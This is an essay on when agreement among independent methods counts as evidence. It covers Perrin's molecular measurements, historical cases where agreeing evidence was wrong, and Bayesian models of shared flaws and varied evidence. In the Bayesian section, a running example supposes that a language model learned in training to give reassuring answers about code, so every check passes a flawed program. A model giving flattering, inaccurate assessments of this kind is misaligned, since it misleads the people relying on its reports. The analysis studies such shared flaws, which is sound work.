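Many rival explanations for Brownian motion had already failed by the time Perrin began. Besides Gouy's tests, experimenters had tried the effects of heat, cold, magnetism and electricity. Some had kept the same grains on slides for up to twenty years, and the grains were still moving, which was hard to explain by a temporary outside disturbance.

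Perrin could then test the pattern of the movement. Einstein had shown that random molecular collisions should produce displacements that follow the normal distribution, a bell-shaped curve. If an experimenter records 500 displacements along one direction, about 340 should be smaller than one standard deviation, a measure of their typical size, and only about 23 should be larger than two standard deviations. A steady current would move the centre of the curve away from zero. According to Mayo, Perrin checked 500 displacements against the expected distribution before using them to calculate N.

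Mayo concludes that these tests succeeded without evidence from the blue of the sky or the radiation of furnaces. Perrin had to eliminate experimental artefacts before he could obtain a reliable N to compare with other values. Mayo accepts that Salmon and Cartwright correctly describe the usual argument for the existence of atoms, but she thinks they skipped the experimental work that made it possible and that "molecular reality came later."

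Even on her account, Perrin's test of the molecular explanation depended on an agreement between two different phenomena, as well as on the quality of the experiment. Any large number of small, unrelated pushes will produce a normal distribution, whatever causes them. To connect the pushes with the molecules of the kinetic theory, Perrin also had to compare the spread of the displacements with the spread that the theory predicted. That prediction used a value of N near 70 × 10²² obtained from gases.

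### One trusted method

Robert Hudson goes further than Mayo and denies that the agreement was useful evidence at all. Chen and Hricko report his view that reasoning from agreement is uninformative at best and misleading at worst, because it can seem to confirm an experimenter's faulty assumptions. Hudson thinks that Perrin trusted one method, the height distribution, and used its value to check the other methods.

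Hudson calls this calibration, but nobody had established the correct value of N beforehand. Perrin's standard was the measurement he believed most. His behaviour sometimes fits this description. He called the height method direct, and when Henri's results conflicted with Einstein's formula, he doubted the formula before he doubted his own experiments.

But the height method was one of the less accurate ones, so correcting the other results to match it would have made most of them worse. A standard also needs justification. Coko argues that Perrin defended the assumptions behind the height method by showing that its result agreed with the kinetic theory of gases. If so, Perrin needed agreement to justify his standard.

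Hudson does believe in molecules. He thinks that supporters of the atomic theory kept adding detail to their picture and that experiments kept confirming the additions. People who thought matter was continuous had no comparable record.

### Counting things that nobody can see

Chen and Hricko argue that a number can be evidence that molecules exist because separate things can be counted. By their number-per-unit criterion, scientists have good reason to believe in things they cannot see if they can find out by experiment how many there are in a fixed amount of a substance. Chen and Hricko think Perrin met this criterion by showing that N is a constant with a definite value.

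Chen and Hricko admit that the criterion has exceptions. We can count the characters in a novel, though they are not real, and dark matter may be real without consisting of separate particles. Chen and Hricko therefore apply the criterion only in experiments, and only to things that would be countable if they existed. They add that nobody ever measured the number of particles in a given weight of phlogiston or caloric, the substances that earlier chemists used to explain burning and heat.

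On this reading, Perrin proved only that matter consists of separate particles too small to see, and that a mole of any substance (the amount whose weight in grams equals its molecular weight) contains the same number of them. He did not show that the atoms of an element are identical and indivisible, a claim that turned out to be false. He also did not confirm the kinetic theory, whose equations he used as tools.

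But Perrin's Brownian experiments may not have counted anything, because their formulas contain N only in the combination R/N, an amount of energy per degree of temperature. A critic could accept that the same amount turns up in many phenomena and still say that it is just a constant of nature. The experiments on charged droplets and alpha particles support the counting argument better than the Brownian values do, because they revealed separate units of charge and single particles. Chen and Hricko nevertheless base their account mainly on the Brownian experiments.

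### Measurement that depends on a theory

Bas van Fraassen doubts that the existence of molecules was the real issue. In Coko's summary, van Fraassen holds that Perrin provided "empirical grounding" for N, one of the most important quantities in the kinetic theory.

Van Fraassen thinks that measurement in science normally depends on theory. For example, if an experimenter hangs two unequal weights from a cord over a pulley, the heavier one falls with an acceleration that depends on the ratio of the two masses. The experimenter can calculate the ratio from the acceleration, but only by using Newton's laws. Somebody who rejected those laws would have no reason to call the result a measurement of mass. In van Fraassen's view, a theory has to provide a way of measuring each quantity it uses, and different ways of measuring the same quantity have to agree. To avoid circular reasoning, it must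 also be possible for the measurements to contradict the theory.

For most of the nineteenth century the atomic theory could not meet this demand. In the 1820s the chemist Jean-Baptiste Dumas measured the densities of mercury and sulphur vapour and could not reconcile them with Avogadro's hypothesis. He later said that he would like to erase the word "atom" from science. Van Fraassen thinks Dumas was complaining that the measurements did not agree, though philosophers often take the remark as a prejudice against invisible things. Perrin's measurements did agree, and van Fraassen cares about this as much as Salmon does, but he draws only the weaker conclusion that physicists had good reason to continue with atomic models and give up the alternatives.

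He is also cautious because Perrin's models mostly treated molecules as hard, elastic spheres, which scientists already knew was inadequate. For a gas of smooth spheres, the theory predicted a ratio of about 1.67 between the heat capacities at constant pressure and at constant volume, but experiments had given about 1.4. Taking Perrin's agreement as proof of the theory would therefore mean accepting a theory that other measurements contradicted.

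Alan Chalmers published a reply to van Fraassen in 2011. According to Chen and Hricko, he recommended splitting a theory into separate claims and asking which of them the experiments support. For example, Perrin's height formula does not use the shape or hardness of molecules, so the failure of the hard-sphere model does not undermine it. Chalmers concluded that Perrin's case for atoms and molecules was stronger than any earlier one. He also used an argument from coincidence, saying that such varied evidence would be unlikely to fit the kinetic theory unless the theory was at least roughly right.

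In *Atomism Vindicated?*, a 2009 chapter, Chalmers wrote that the experiments of Perrin and of the physicists who discovered the electron left little room for doubt that there are particles far too small to observe directly. He did not think the experiments vindicated the philosophers who had looked for the ultimate structure of matter, because the atoms of modern science have parts.

His reply answers the objection about hard spheres well, but it leaves in place the assumption that a grain has the same average energy as a molecule. Without that assumption, we can't use Perrin's grains to work out how many molecules there are.

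### From the grains to the molecules

In *Implications for Molecular-Kinetic Theory* (2020), a chapter of their book about Perrin, George Smith and Raghav Seth ask how his findings bear on the theory of molecules without assuming that the energies he measured match those of the molecules in the liquid.

One of Perrin's results, an N of 70.5 × 10²², corresponds to an average kinetic energy of about 5.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules per grain at 20 °C. His other Brownian experiments gave similar energies, whatever the grains and liquids. This is an impressive discovery about grains, but a person could accept it and still ask what it has to do with molecules. Smith and Seth look for a link in the parallels between grains and the molecules of the kinetic theory, such as how they thin out with height and how they diffuse. They also consider whether there is a continuity between a grain and the liquid around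 it.

Smith and Seth call Perrin's practice theory-mediated measurement. When scientists cannot measure a quantity directly, they measure something else and use a theory to work out the value. Smith and Seth argue that Perrin's measurements were excellent examples of this, despite later doubts about whether he had gained experimental access to molecules. William Demopoulos had similarly high hopes for the practice. According to Ben-Menahem's (2023) review of his book *On Theories*, Demopoulos thought it gave theories a firmer basis than other accounts of evidence could.

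A measurement that relies on theory can establish that a value stays stable when the conditions change. That stability makes the remaining discrepancies informative, though it does not prove every assumption in the calculation. Costantin, for example, could notice the effect of the wall only because Perrin's values were otherwise fairly steady.

Miyake and Smith (2023), in *Realism, physical meaningfulness, and molecular spectroscopy*, think philosophers have paid too much attention to Perrin. They argue that stable theory-mediated measurements of molecular properties became possible only after the late 1920s, and that the debate about whether molecules are real is best settled using evidence from this later period. If they are right, many physicists became confident that molecules were real well before the best evidence was available.

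### What another case would need

The company in the opening example used five methods and found no concealed weakness in its program with any of them. These accounts differ greatly on the conditions under which the company, or anyone else with agreeing results, deserves the same credit as Perrin.

| Account | What a new case would need |
|---|---|
| Salmon and Hacking | Methods so different that a shared flaw is an unlikely explanation of their agreement |
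| Coko | Different assumptions, no adjustment of one result to another, some reliable methods, close agreement where many results were possible, and a good explanation of any result that disagrees |
| Cartwright | A causal link between the thing under study and the results, which experimenters can test |
| Mayo | Tests that would very probably have given a different result if the claim were false |
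| Hudson | One method that deserves trust by itself and can serve as a check on the rest |
| Chen and Hricko | Separate things of some kind, and an experiment that counts them |
| Van Fraassen | A theory that provides ways of measuring its quantities, with results that agree and could have contradicted it |
| Chalmers | Evidence for each part of the theory that the conclusion depends on |
| Smith and Seth | A value that stays stable when conditions change, and a separate argument connecting the thing measured with the thing that nobody can reach |

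Mayo's condition would be awkward for the company, which would have to show that its methods would probably have reported a weakness if the program had contained one. A method that approves every program gives no evidence about this one, and adding four more like it would not help.

The numerical agreement that Coko emphasizes is also hard to get from a question with only two answers. If a coin toss decided each method's answer, all five would still agree one time in sixteen. Perrin's values could have fallen almost anywhere, so their closeness was much harder to attribute to chance. The agreement among the company's five methods would be more like his if they had all picked out the same faulty line among several million, but none of them found anything.

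## Historical cases in which agreeing evidence was wrong

Perrin's methods agreed about something that exists, but for about twenty years microbiologists had similarly consistent evidence for a part of the bacterial cell that they now think does not exist. Nineteenth-century physicists and geologists made similar estimates of the Earth's age that were far too low. For more than a decade, physicists trusted a value for the electron's charge that was wrong by many times its stated uncertainty. Later research explains what went wrong in each case.

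### The mesosome

Around 1960, electron microscopists began to report bag-shaped membranes, which they called mesosomes, inside bacteria. Mesosomes were visible only under an electron microscope, which works in a vacuum, so nobody could observe them in a living cell. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Biology*, microscopists had to fix the cell, usually with osmium tetroxide, a chemical that preserves its structure. They then either embedded it and cut it into very thin slices, or froze it quickly and cracked it open along its membranes. Freezing could require an additive such as glycol to limit ice damage.

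Mesosomes appeared under a variety of these conditions. Later, they were absent from more and more pictures, and experiments showed that the fixatives damaged membranes and produced the mesosomes. By the mid-1980s microbiologists had concluded that the structure was an artefact. Chemical treatment could cause the same error in both sliced and frozen samples, so the two methods were less independent than they had seemed.

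The historian Nicolas Rasmussen argued in 1993 that robustness had failed a fair test. As Culp (1994) reports in *Defending Robustness*, he pointed out that microscopists had spent fifteen years treating pictures from different preparations as evidence for mesosomes. He also thought they faced what the sociologist Harry Collins calls the experimenter's regress, because they could trust a picture only if the preparation was good but judged the preparation by whether it gave the right picture.

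Culp replied that a fuller reading of the research showed microscopists had used robustness to correct the mistake. In her view, evidence is more robust when it comes from more varied methods that depend on different theoretical assumptions. She argued that the more robust evidence eventually counted against the existence of mesosomes, and that microscopists were right to reject them for that reason.

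Hudson (1999), in *Mesosomes*, denies that microscopists reasoned this way. He thinks they used "reliable process reasoning", which means trusting a picture only as far as they had reason to trust the process that made it. They believed in mesosomes while the preparation seemed sound, and stopped when experiments showed that it was not. The philosopher Marcel Weber similarly sees the decisive work as an ordinary demonstration that the fixative caused the mesosomes.

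Culp's account requires a way to decide which of two conflicting bodies of evidence is more robust, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody has provided one. Hudson's account explains more, because damage from the fixatives would produce both the early agreement and the later disagreement. But microscopists could blame the fixatives only after varying them, which is the kind of deliberate variation Levins used to build his genetic model. Rasmussen's example is therefore a strong argument against relying on a large number of preparations, but a much weaker one against varying the ingredient they share.

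### Kelvin's ages for the Earth and the Sun

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, tried to calculate the age of the Earth from its heat. In *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth* (1862), he assumed that it had started as a hot ball of solid rock, all at one temperature, and had been cooling by conduction ever since. Miners knew that rock gets warmer with depth. In a cooling solid, this increase is steep at first and becomes gentler as the cooling spreads inward, so its present value gives the time since cooling began:

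t = V² / (πκG²)

V is how much hotter the rock originally was than the surface, κ measures how quickly heat spreads through rock, and G is the rate at which temperature increases with depth. Kelvin took V as 7,000 °F, κ as 400 square feet a year and G as 1 °F for every 50 feet, which gives about 98 million years. He was unsure about the melting point of rock and how well rock conducts heat at high temperatures, so he allowed a range of 20 million to 400 million years.

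Kelvin assumed that the Sun formed from smaller bodies that fell together under gravity, and that their collisions produced its heat. Dividing the total heat by the rate at which the Sun loses it gives the Sun's age. With modern figures, this heat could have kept a Sun of uniform density shining for about 19 million years, and one with a denser centre for longer. Kelvin concluded in *On the Age of the Sun's Heat* (1862) that the Sun had probably not lit the Earth for 100 million years, and almost certainly not for 500 million.

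Kelvin later added an argument from the tides, which slow the Earth's rotation. If the Earth had solidified while spinning much faster, it would be flatter than it is. This gave him a loose upper limit of roughly a billion years for the Earth's age. By 1897 he had narrowed his estimate to between 20 and 40 million years.

Some geologists reached similar figures. In 1860 John Phillips estimated about 96 million years from the thickness of sedimentary rocks and the rate at which sediment collects. In 1899 John Joly divided the sodium in the sea by the amount that rivers add each year and obtained 80 to 90 million years.

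The Earth is actually about 4,540 million years old, and the Sun is slightly older. Kelvin's figure of 98 million was too low by a factor of 46. The main errors behind the estimates were different:

| Estimate | Result (millions of years) | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling of the Earth | 98, within a range of 20 to 400 | Heat does not move through the deep interior by conduction alone |
| Heat of the Sun | Probably under 100 | Nuclear fusion, not gravity, supplies most of the Sun's heat |
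| Tides and the Earth's shape | Roughly 1,000 at most | The Earth can change shape after it solidifies |
| Sodium in the sea | 80 to 90 | The sea loses sodium as well as gaining it |

Kelvin's calculations of the ages of the Earth and the Sun also shared the assumption that neither had an undiscovered source of heat. He acknowledged this and made an exception for sources "now unknown to us". Radioactivity turned out to heat the Earth and fusion to heat the Sun, so the shared assumption seems to explain why both ages were wrong.

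That explanation works for the Sun but not very well for the Earth. In Kelvin's model, only about the outer 100 kilometres had cooled much after 98 million years. Radioactive heat from deeper down would not have had time to reach the surface, and the geophysicists Philip England, Peter Molnar and Frank Richter argued in 2007 that including radioactivity would have barely changed his answer. His larger mistake was to treat the interior as rigid. Hot rock deep in the Earth flows slowly and carries heat upwards, which keeps the temperature gradient near the surface steep for much longer. In 1895, before radioactivity was discovered, John Perry, an engineer who had once been Kelvin's assistant, pointed out that if heat moved more easily through the interior, the Earth could be billions of years old.

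The agreement was therefore partly luck, and less impressive than it looked. Kelvin's ranges were so wide that they were almost bound to overlap. The geologists had to guess at rates of deposition and erosion, and after 1862 most of them knew what limit the physicists had set. Joly's figure cannot count as independent in Coko's genetic sense, although Phillips had published his estimate before Kelvin's two papers. A new dating method exposed the error. By 1907 the chemist Bertram Boltwood had used the lead that builds up in uranium minerals to get ages of up to about two billion years.

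### The electron's charge after Millikan

Robert Millikan measured e, the charge of the electron, by timing charged oil drops as they fell through air and as an electric field pulled them up. *On the Elementary Electrical Charge and the Avogadro Constant* (Millikan, 1913) lists the quantities he needed for the calculation, including the densities of the oil and air, the field strength, the speeds of the drops and the viscosity of the air.

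The viscosity enters the calculation of e twice, in the size of a drop and in the drag on it, so e is proportional to the viscosity raised to the power 3/2. A viscosity that is 0.4% too low therefore makes e 0.6% too low. The error is the same for every drop, so measuring thousands of them does not reduce it. According to NIST's *Introduction to the constants for nonexperts*, Millikan's final value in 1917 was (4.774 ± 0.002) × 10⁻¹⁰ electrostatic units. The modern value is 4.803 × 10⁻¹⁰, so he was wrong by nearly fifteen times his stated uncertainty.

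The physicist Richard Feynman told a well-known story about what happened next. He said that each new measurement was a little higher than the last, because experimenters looked hard for mistakes when they were far above Millikan's value and less hard when they were close to it. SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) collects published values that make it possible to check. These are the main experimental ones up to 1937:

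| Year | Experimenter | Method | e (× 10⁻¹⁰ electrostatic units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1917 | Millikan | Oil drops | 4.774 |
| 1928 | Wadlund | X-rays | 4.774 |
| 1929 | Bäcklin | X-rays | 4.793 |
| 1931 | Bearden | X-rays | 4.806 |
| 1935 | Bäcklin | X-rays | 4.805 |
| 1935 | Bearden | X-rays | 4.804 |
| 1936 | Kellström | Oil drops | 4.818 |
| 1936 | Bäcklin and Flemberg | Oil drops | 4.752 |
| 1937 | von Friesen | Electron diffraction | 4.796 |

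The measured values do not seem to have climbed gradually over a long period. The X-ray values rose from Millikan's figure to slightly above the modern one in three years, and the two later oil-drop values fell on opposite sides of the modern value. SciPython finds only two experiments without oil drops that seem tied to Millikan's result, and Bäcklin's 1929 uncertainty range included the modern value. Wadlund's exact match with Millikan's value is therefore the most suspicious case.

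Physicists did defer to Millikan. DavePhD, a contributor to an online forum for sceptics, quotes a 1935 article which recalled that in 1929 the true value seemed very likely to lie between 4.768 and 4.772. By 1935, the article was describing two rival values more than 0.7% apart. The record supports a shared error in viscosity as the main cause of the wrong value, though physicists' expectations may also have played a part. It can't completely rule out Feynman's explanation, because SciPython lists no values between 1917 and 1928 and published results don't show what experimenters discarded.

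The X-ray method exposed the error because it did not depend on a value for viscosity. Physicists measured the spacing of atoms in a crystal, used it to find Avogadro's number, and divided the total charge on a mole of ions by that number to get e. Earlier X-ray work could not provide this check because physicists had calculated the spacing from Millikan's value of e. The two methods became independent only after physicists measured X-ray wavelengths with finely ruled gratings. NIST reports that investigators then traced the disagreement to a subtle experimental error one of Millikan's students had made in measuring viscosity. With a correct viscosity, Millikan's old data agreed with the X-ray value.

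### How expectation can make results agree

Other measurements provide better evidence that expectations influenced results. Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* describes how Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas measured a number that relates an electron's magnetism to its rotation. They expected 1 and got 1.02, although the correct value is about 2. The American physicist Samuel Barnett had independently obtained 2.0 and 2.3. After he heard about their result, he repeated his experiments and reported values between 1.1 and 1.4, which roughly agreed with theirs but were also wrong.

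This can happen even if the two laboratories share no faulty instrument or physical assumption, as long as the investigators know what answer to expect. Jeng also reports a case in which everyone knew the right answer. The ratio between two versions of the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance, should have been 1 if the calibrations were correct. Given their stated uncertainties, the published measurements had only a 1 in 200 chance of clustering as closely around 1 as they did.

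A blind analysis hides the answer until the work is finished, so researchers can't adjust the work toward the result they expect. The physicist William Fairbank and his colleagues had measured electric charges of about one third of the elementary charge, e, on small metal spheres, as expected if free quarks were present. They then added an unknown random number to their raw data and repeated the calculations. When they removed the number, the charges were 0.19e and 0.25e, which fitted no major theory. *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* gives an earlier example, in which Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. The result depended on an angle in his apparatus, which he did not measure accurately until he was ready to publish.

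It is harder to say how common the problem is. *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (2023) discusses past measurements of four physical quantities. By a standard measure of mismatch, new results were about twice as close to the previous averages as to the values physicists accept now. The researchers who made the comparison did not regard it as proof of bias. Blind analysis can also lead researchers to miss a fault in the apparatus or an unexpected discovery, because they cannot see their results.

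### Stegenga's objection

Agreement can also come from choosing which methods to count. In the volume edited by Soler and colleagues, the philosopher Jacob Stegenga argues that evidence from different methods usually conflicts. He thinks philosophers overlook this because they study famous successes, and agreement is easier to see once people have forgotten the results that did not fit.

His example is how influenza spreads. Doctors tended to think that it spread by close contact, because outbreaks rarely covered large distances and staff seldom caught it from patients they did not care for closely. Many virologists thought it could also travel through the air. They cited a grounded aeroplane on which one passenger infected many others, experiments in which prisoners breathed the virus through filters, and mathematical models of sneezes. Someone who counted only one group's evidence would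 find that it agreed, but the answer it supported would depend on which group they chose. The company with the suspect program would have a similar problem if it had tried twenty elicitation methods and reported only the five that matched.

Stegenga adds that results from different methods often can't be compared directly. For example, a result in mice is evidence about patients only with further assumptions. There is also no clear rule for counting methods. He considers treating two methods as different when they rely on different doubtful assumptions, but he sees no general way to identify which assumptions are doubtful.

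One reply is that robustness applies to evidence that agrees, so conflicting evidence is not a counterexample to it. Stegenga accepts this but argues that robustness gives scientists no guidance when their methods disagree, which is when they most need it. The philosopher Allan Franklin recommends settling such conflicts by collecting more evidence from independent methods. Stegenga thinks this is likely to make matters worse, because the conflict arose from using several methods.

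The history of the electron's charge supports Franklin's view. The X-ray method gave a conflicting result, and physicists found the incorrect viscosity value by investigating the conflict. They could do so because they had two advantages that the influenza researchers lacked. Both methods were precise enough that a difference of 0.6% needed an explanation, and each calculation had few inputs to check.

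Another objection, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that Stegenga did not discuss Culp's example of DNA sequencing. Different sequencing techniques often agree, although they use different biochemical processes and depend on different theories. Several methods can also be useful without agreeing on the main question. The philosopher Kent Staley points out that one method can test an assumption behind another, as Perrin did when he counted grains to check Stokes's law. Stegenga calls this a compelling way to see the value of varied evidence.

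Stegenga claims that evidence usually conflicts, but he accepts that the influenza case only illustrates this and does not show how often it happens. The mesosome, Kelvin's ages and Millikan's charge cannot show how often agreement misleads either, because people retell these cases for their wrong results. People retell Perrin's success because he was right, so it is biased in the other direction. To estimate the rate, someone would have to choose a set of questions before knowing how they turned out, record every method tried on them, and count how often the methods agreed on a wrong answer.

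## Probability models of agreeing evidence

Another approach is to assume error rates for some methods and calculate how much their agreement should count. Philosophers usually do this with Bayesian probability, which treats a probability as a degree of belief and gives rules for updating it on new evidence. The results depend heavily on assumptions about what a method does when it goes wrong.

### Why independent results multiply

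Take a method that returns yes or no about some claim. Its likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a yes is if the claim is true than if it is false. If the method returns yes 90% of the time when the claim is true and 30% of the time when it is false, the ratio for a yes is 3. Bayes's theorem then gives a simple rule for the odds, which are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

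odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Someone who starts at even odds and sees one yes from this method ends at 3 to 1, or a probability of 0.75.

Two results need a joint probability. For results E₁ and E₂ and a claim H, it is always true that

P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H and E₁)

where the bar means "given". Under conditional independence, E₁ makes no difference to the last term, which is just P(E₂ | H). The same step works when H is false. Dividing the expression for a true claim by the one for a false claim gives

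LR(E₁ and E₂) = LR(E₁) × LR(E₂)

Stegenga and Menon credit this derivation to Elliott Sober and use it in *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (2017) to explain why agreement can strengthen a case. If both results favour the claim, both ratios are above 1, so their product is larger than either.

The company with the suspect program can apply the rule to the claim that the program contains no concealed weakness. Suppose the company starts at even odds, and each of its five methods always returns yes if the program is clean and returns yes one time in three if it is not. Each yes has a ratio of 3, so five have a combined ratio of 3⁵, or 243, and the probability that the program is clean rises to 243/244, or about 0.996.

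### A flaw that every method shares

The next case adds a 0.2 chance of a shared flaw that makes all the methods return yes whatever the truth. For example, the language model might have learned in training to give reassuring answers about code, and this tendency might affect all five methods.

If the program does contain a weakness, five yeses can result from the flaw, with probability 0.2, or from five separate mistakes without it, with probability 0.8 × 1/243 ≈ 0.003, for a total of 0.203. If the program is clean, five yeses are certain, so the likelihood ratio is 1/0.203, or 4.92, and the probability that the program is clean is only 0.83.

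Adding more methods would barely raise the ratio, because it reduces only the 0.003. No number of unanimous methods could raise the ratio above 1/0.2, or 5. The company would do far better to investigate the flaw. If it could cut the chance of the flaw from 0.2 to 0.02, the same five answers would have a ratio of about 42.

The flaw does this damage by breaking conditional independence. When the program contains a weakness, each method has a 47% chance of missing it. Once we know that one method has missed it, the chance that another will too rises to 62%, because the first miss makes it more likely that the flaw is present.

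So far the methods have never rejected a clean program. A more realistic method might return yes with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. With the same flaw, the ratio for n unanimous methods is

(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9ⁿ) / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3ⁿ)

| Number of methods, all returning yes | Yes always if true, 1/3 if false, no flaw | Same methods with the flaw | Yes 0.9 if true, 0.3 if false, with the flaw |
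|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.14 | 2.09 |
| 2 | 9 | 3.46 | 3.12 |
| 3 | 27 | 4.35 | 3.53 |
| 4 | 81 | 4.76 | 3.51 |
| 5 | 243 | 4.92 | 3.33 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 5.00 | 2.39 |

In the last column, support peaks at three methods and then falls, although every method agrees. Sound methods with a 10% miss rate should sometimes disagree. Even if the claim were true, ten of them would all return yes only 35% of the time, whereas the flaw produces ten yeses every time. Each further yes therefore makes the flaw more probable. If the claim starts at even odds, the flaw's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.46 after five yeses and 0.59 after ten. The ratio stays above 1, so ten yeses still support the claim.

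A dissenting result can strengthen the evidence. This flaw makes every method return yes, so a single no rules it out. Nine yeses and one no have a ratio of 3⁹ × (0.1/0.7), or about 2,800, compared with 2.39 for ten yeses. If the flaw misled each method only most of the time, one no would not rule it out, and the dissent would help much less.

### Repeating one instrument or adding another

The variety-of-evidence thesis implies that, all else being equal, two agreeing results from independent instruments support a claim more than two from the same instrument. Bovens and Hartmann (2002) found in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* that this is sometimes false.

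In their model, nobody knows whether an instrument is reliable. With probability r it is, and then it is always right. Otherwise it is a randomizer, which returns yes with probability a whatever the truth. In a simplified version by Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, the likelihood ratios for two yeses work out as follows:

- from one instrument used twice, 1 + r / (a²(1 − r))
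- from two independent instruments, (1 + r / (a(1 − r)))²

If r and a are both 0.2, repeating one instrument gives a ratio of 7.25, while using two instruments gives 5.06. Repetition gives the higher ratio whenever (1 − a)(1 − r) is more than a half. This is possible only if the instrument is probably unreliable and, when unreliable, returns yes less than half the time.

A randomizer of this kind would return two yeses in a row only 4% of the time, so two yeses are evidence that the instrument works. If the claim starts at even odds, the probability that the instrument is reliable rises from 0.2 to 0.38 after one yes and to 0.76 after two. Since a reliable instrument is always right in this model, the claim also becomes more probable. With two instruments, a yes from one is only indirect evidence that the other works.

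Claveau objects that scientific instruments rarely fail by giving random answers. For example, recalculating a suspect correlation from the same data gives the same number whether or not the correlation is a good guide to the cause. He therefore replaces the randomizer with a biased source, which always returns yes or always returns no. Repeating a measurement with a biased source adds nothing, so two independent sources always provide more support than one source used twice.

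The two kinds of failure lead to very different conclusions about long runs. These ratios all assume that r is 0.2 and that an unreliable source has a 0.2 chance of returning yes:

| Number of yeses | One source that may be a randomizer | One source that may be biased | Independent sources of either kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 7.25 | 2.25 | 5.06 |
| 5 | 782 | 2.25 | 57.7 |
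| 10 | 2.4 million | 2.25 | 3,325 |

Bovens and Hartmann's result depends on the assumption that an unreliable instrument will contradict itself if people keep using it. The company can detect random guessing by asking its question in a hundred wordings, since a model that guessed at random would give mixed replies. But this method can't expose a mistake that the model makes consistently.

Real sources may be imperfect even when they are reliable, and informative even when they are biased. Osimani and Landes (2021) model this in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, where reliable sources make random errors and biased ones return yes too often but still respond to the truth. *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, which summarises this work, gives the example of a drug trial whose sponsor wants a favourable result.

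In their model, two positive results from the same source are stronger evidence than two from separate sources only if a positive result from a biased source has a higher likelihood ratio than one from a reliable source. Suppose a reliable trial approves 80% of working drugs and 5% of useless ones, so that its approval has a likelihood ratio of 16, while a biased trial approves every working drug. Repeating the same trial then gives stronger evidence only if the biased trial approves fewer than 1 in 16 useless drugs, or 6.25%. But it must approve more than 5% of them to count as biased, so the range is very narrow. If it approved 30%, and each source had an even chance of being biased, two approvals from separate sources would have a likelihood ratio of 26, compared with 18 for two from the same source.

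Osimani and Landes conclude that varied evidence helps in most realistic cases, because biased sources tend to be very biased. The few exceptions come from their assumption that a biased source can still be informative, even more so than a reliable one.

### Testing different consequences of a claim

Evidence can also vary in what it tests. A hypothesis usually has several consequences, and a scientist can check one of them twice or two different ones. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier kept the biased sources from Claveau's model and added this choice. They found that checking a different consequence can support the hypothesis less than checking the same one again, even when the source is fairly trustworthy.

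A medical case can illustrate one of their numerical examples. A patient has a 50% chance of having a disease with two possible signs. Each sign appears in 33% of people with the disease and 1% of people without it. The clinic that checks for the signs has a 75% chance of being reliable. If it is unreliable, it has a 33% chance of reporting every sign as present, and otherwise it reports every sign as absent.

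When the clinic reports one sign, the probability of disease rises to 0.79. If it tests for the same sign again and gets the same result, the probability stays at 0.79, since neither a reliable nor a biased clinic would change its answer. If it instead reports the other sign as well, the probability drops to 0.67. Only about one sick person in nine has both signs, so the second report makes it more likely that the clinic reports everything as present. The probability of that bias rises from 0.08 at the start to 0.39 after the first report and 0.67 after the second. The values in the last column of the shared-flaw table fall for the same reason.

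In another of their examples, the two sources' reliability is independent, so there is no common bias to suspect. Two reports of the same sign still raise the probability more than reports of different signs do, to 0.85 rather than 0.79. The signs are rarer in this example, appearing in a quarter of sick people. The first report makes its sign fairly likely to be present, so a second source's report of the same sign is easy to believe. The other sign is still improbable, so a report of it is more likely to be a mistake.

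Both examples depend on consequences that often fail to appear even when the hypothesis is true, but almost never appear when it is false. Claveau and Grenier note that many medical tests are similar, in that they are more likely to miss a condition that is present than to detect one that is absent. Checking one consequence twice supported the hypothesis more than checking two different consequences in 28% of the combinations of values they considered when the reliability was shared, and in 18% when it was independent. They warn against reading these figures as probabilities, because nobody knows how often each combination occurs in practice. They recommend treating the variety-of-evidence thesis as a rule of thumb with exceptions.

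Their results were more favourable to independent sources. If the consequences tested stayed the same, two sources with independent reliability always gave more support than sources with shared reliability.

Most real sources are only partly independent. In 2011 the OPERA experiment reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light, and the ICARUS experiment then checked the result. Both used CERN's neutrino beam but had different detectors, so ICARUS could expose a defect in OPERA's detector but not necessarily a problem with the beam. Claveau proposed a formula for such degrees of independence. It implied that a small increase in independence could reduce support for a hypothesis, though only if each source was at least 82% likely to be unreliable. When he and Grenier added independent consequences to the model, they found that this could happen however reliable the sources were.

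Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, traces these failures to Claveau's formula, which sets the probability that both sources are reliable at r raised to the power 1 + δ, where δ runs from 0 for fully shared reliability to 1 for full independence. Claveau treated the two kinds of bias the same way. Landes shows that some combinations of values give a negative probability that one source is reliable while the other is biased. For example, the probability is about −0.03% when r is 2.5%, 90% of unreliable sources are biased towards yes, and δ is 0.2.

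Landes instead takes a weighted average of the probabilities for full dependence and full independence. The probability of two yeses then changes linearly as independence increases, both for a true claim and for a false one, so the ratio between them can only rise throughout or fall throughout. No new failures appear between full dependence and full independence in Claveau's original model, in Bovens and Hartmann's, or in Osimani and Landes's.

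This is a good reply to the failures that come from degrees of independence, but it does not affect the clinic example, which uses only the two ends of the scale. It also depends on the weighted average correctly describing partial independence. Some of Claveau's failures involve no negative probabilities, and Landes attributes these to the odd shape of Claveau's curves. The probabilities for two real instruments that share some parts may not follow a straight line either.

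### Different materials, dependent results

Scientists can tell whether two methods use different equipment or theories much more easily than whether the methods' errors are related. Stegenga and Menon call a difference in equipment or theories ontic independence. Salmon appealed to it when he stressed the variety of Perrin's phenomena, as did Hacking when he compared microscopes. Stegenga and Menon argue that ontic independence does not guarantee the conditional independence that the multiplication rule requires.

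Their main example is a murder. Half the suspects come from La Jolla, a part of San Diego. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood at the scene. Laboratories analyse hair and blood with different tools and no important assumptions in common, so the two clues are ontically independent. Among the suspects, the proportions are:

| | From La Jolla | From elsewhere |
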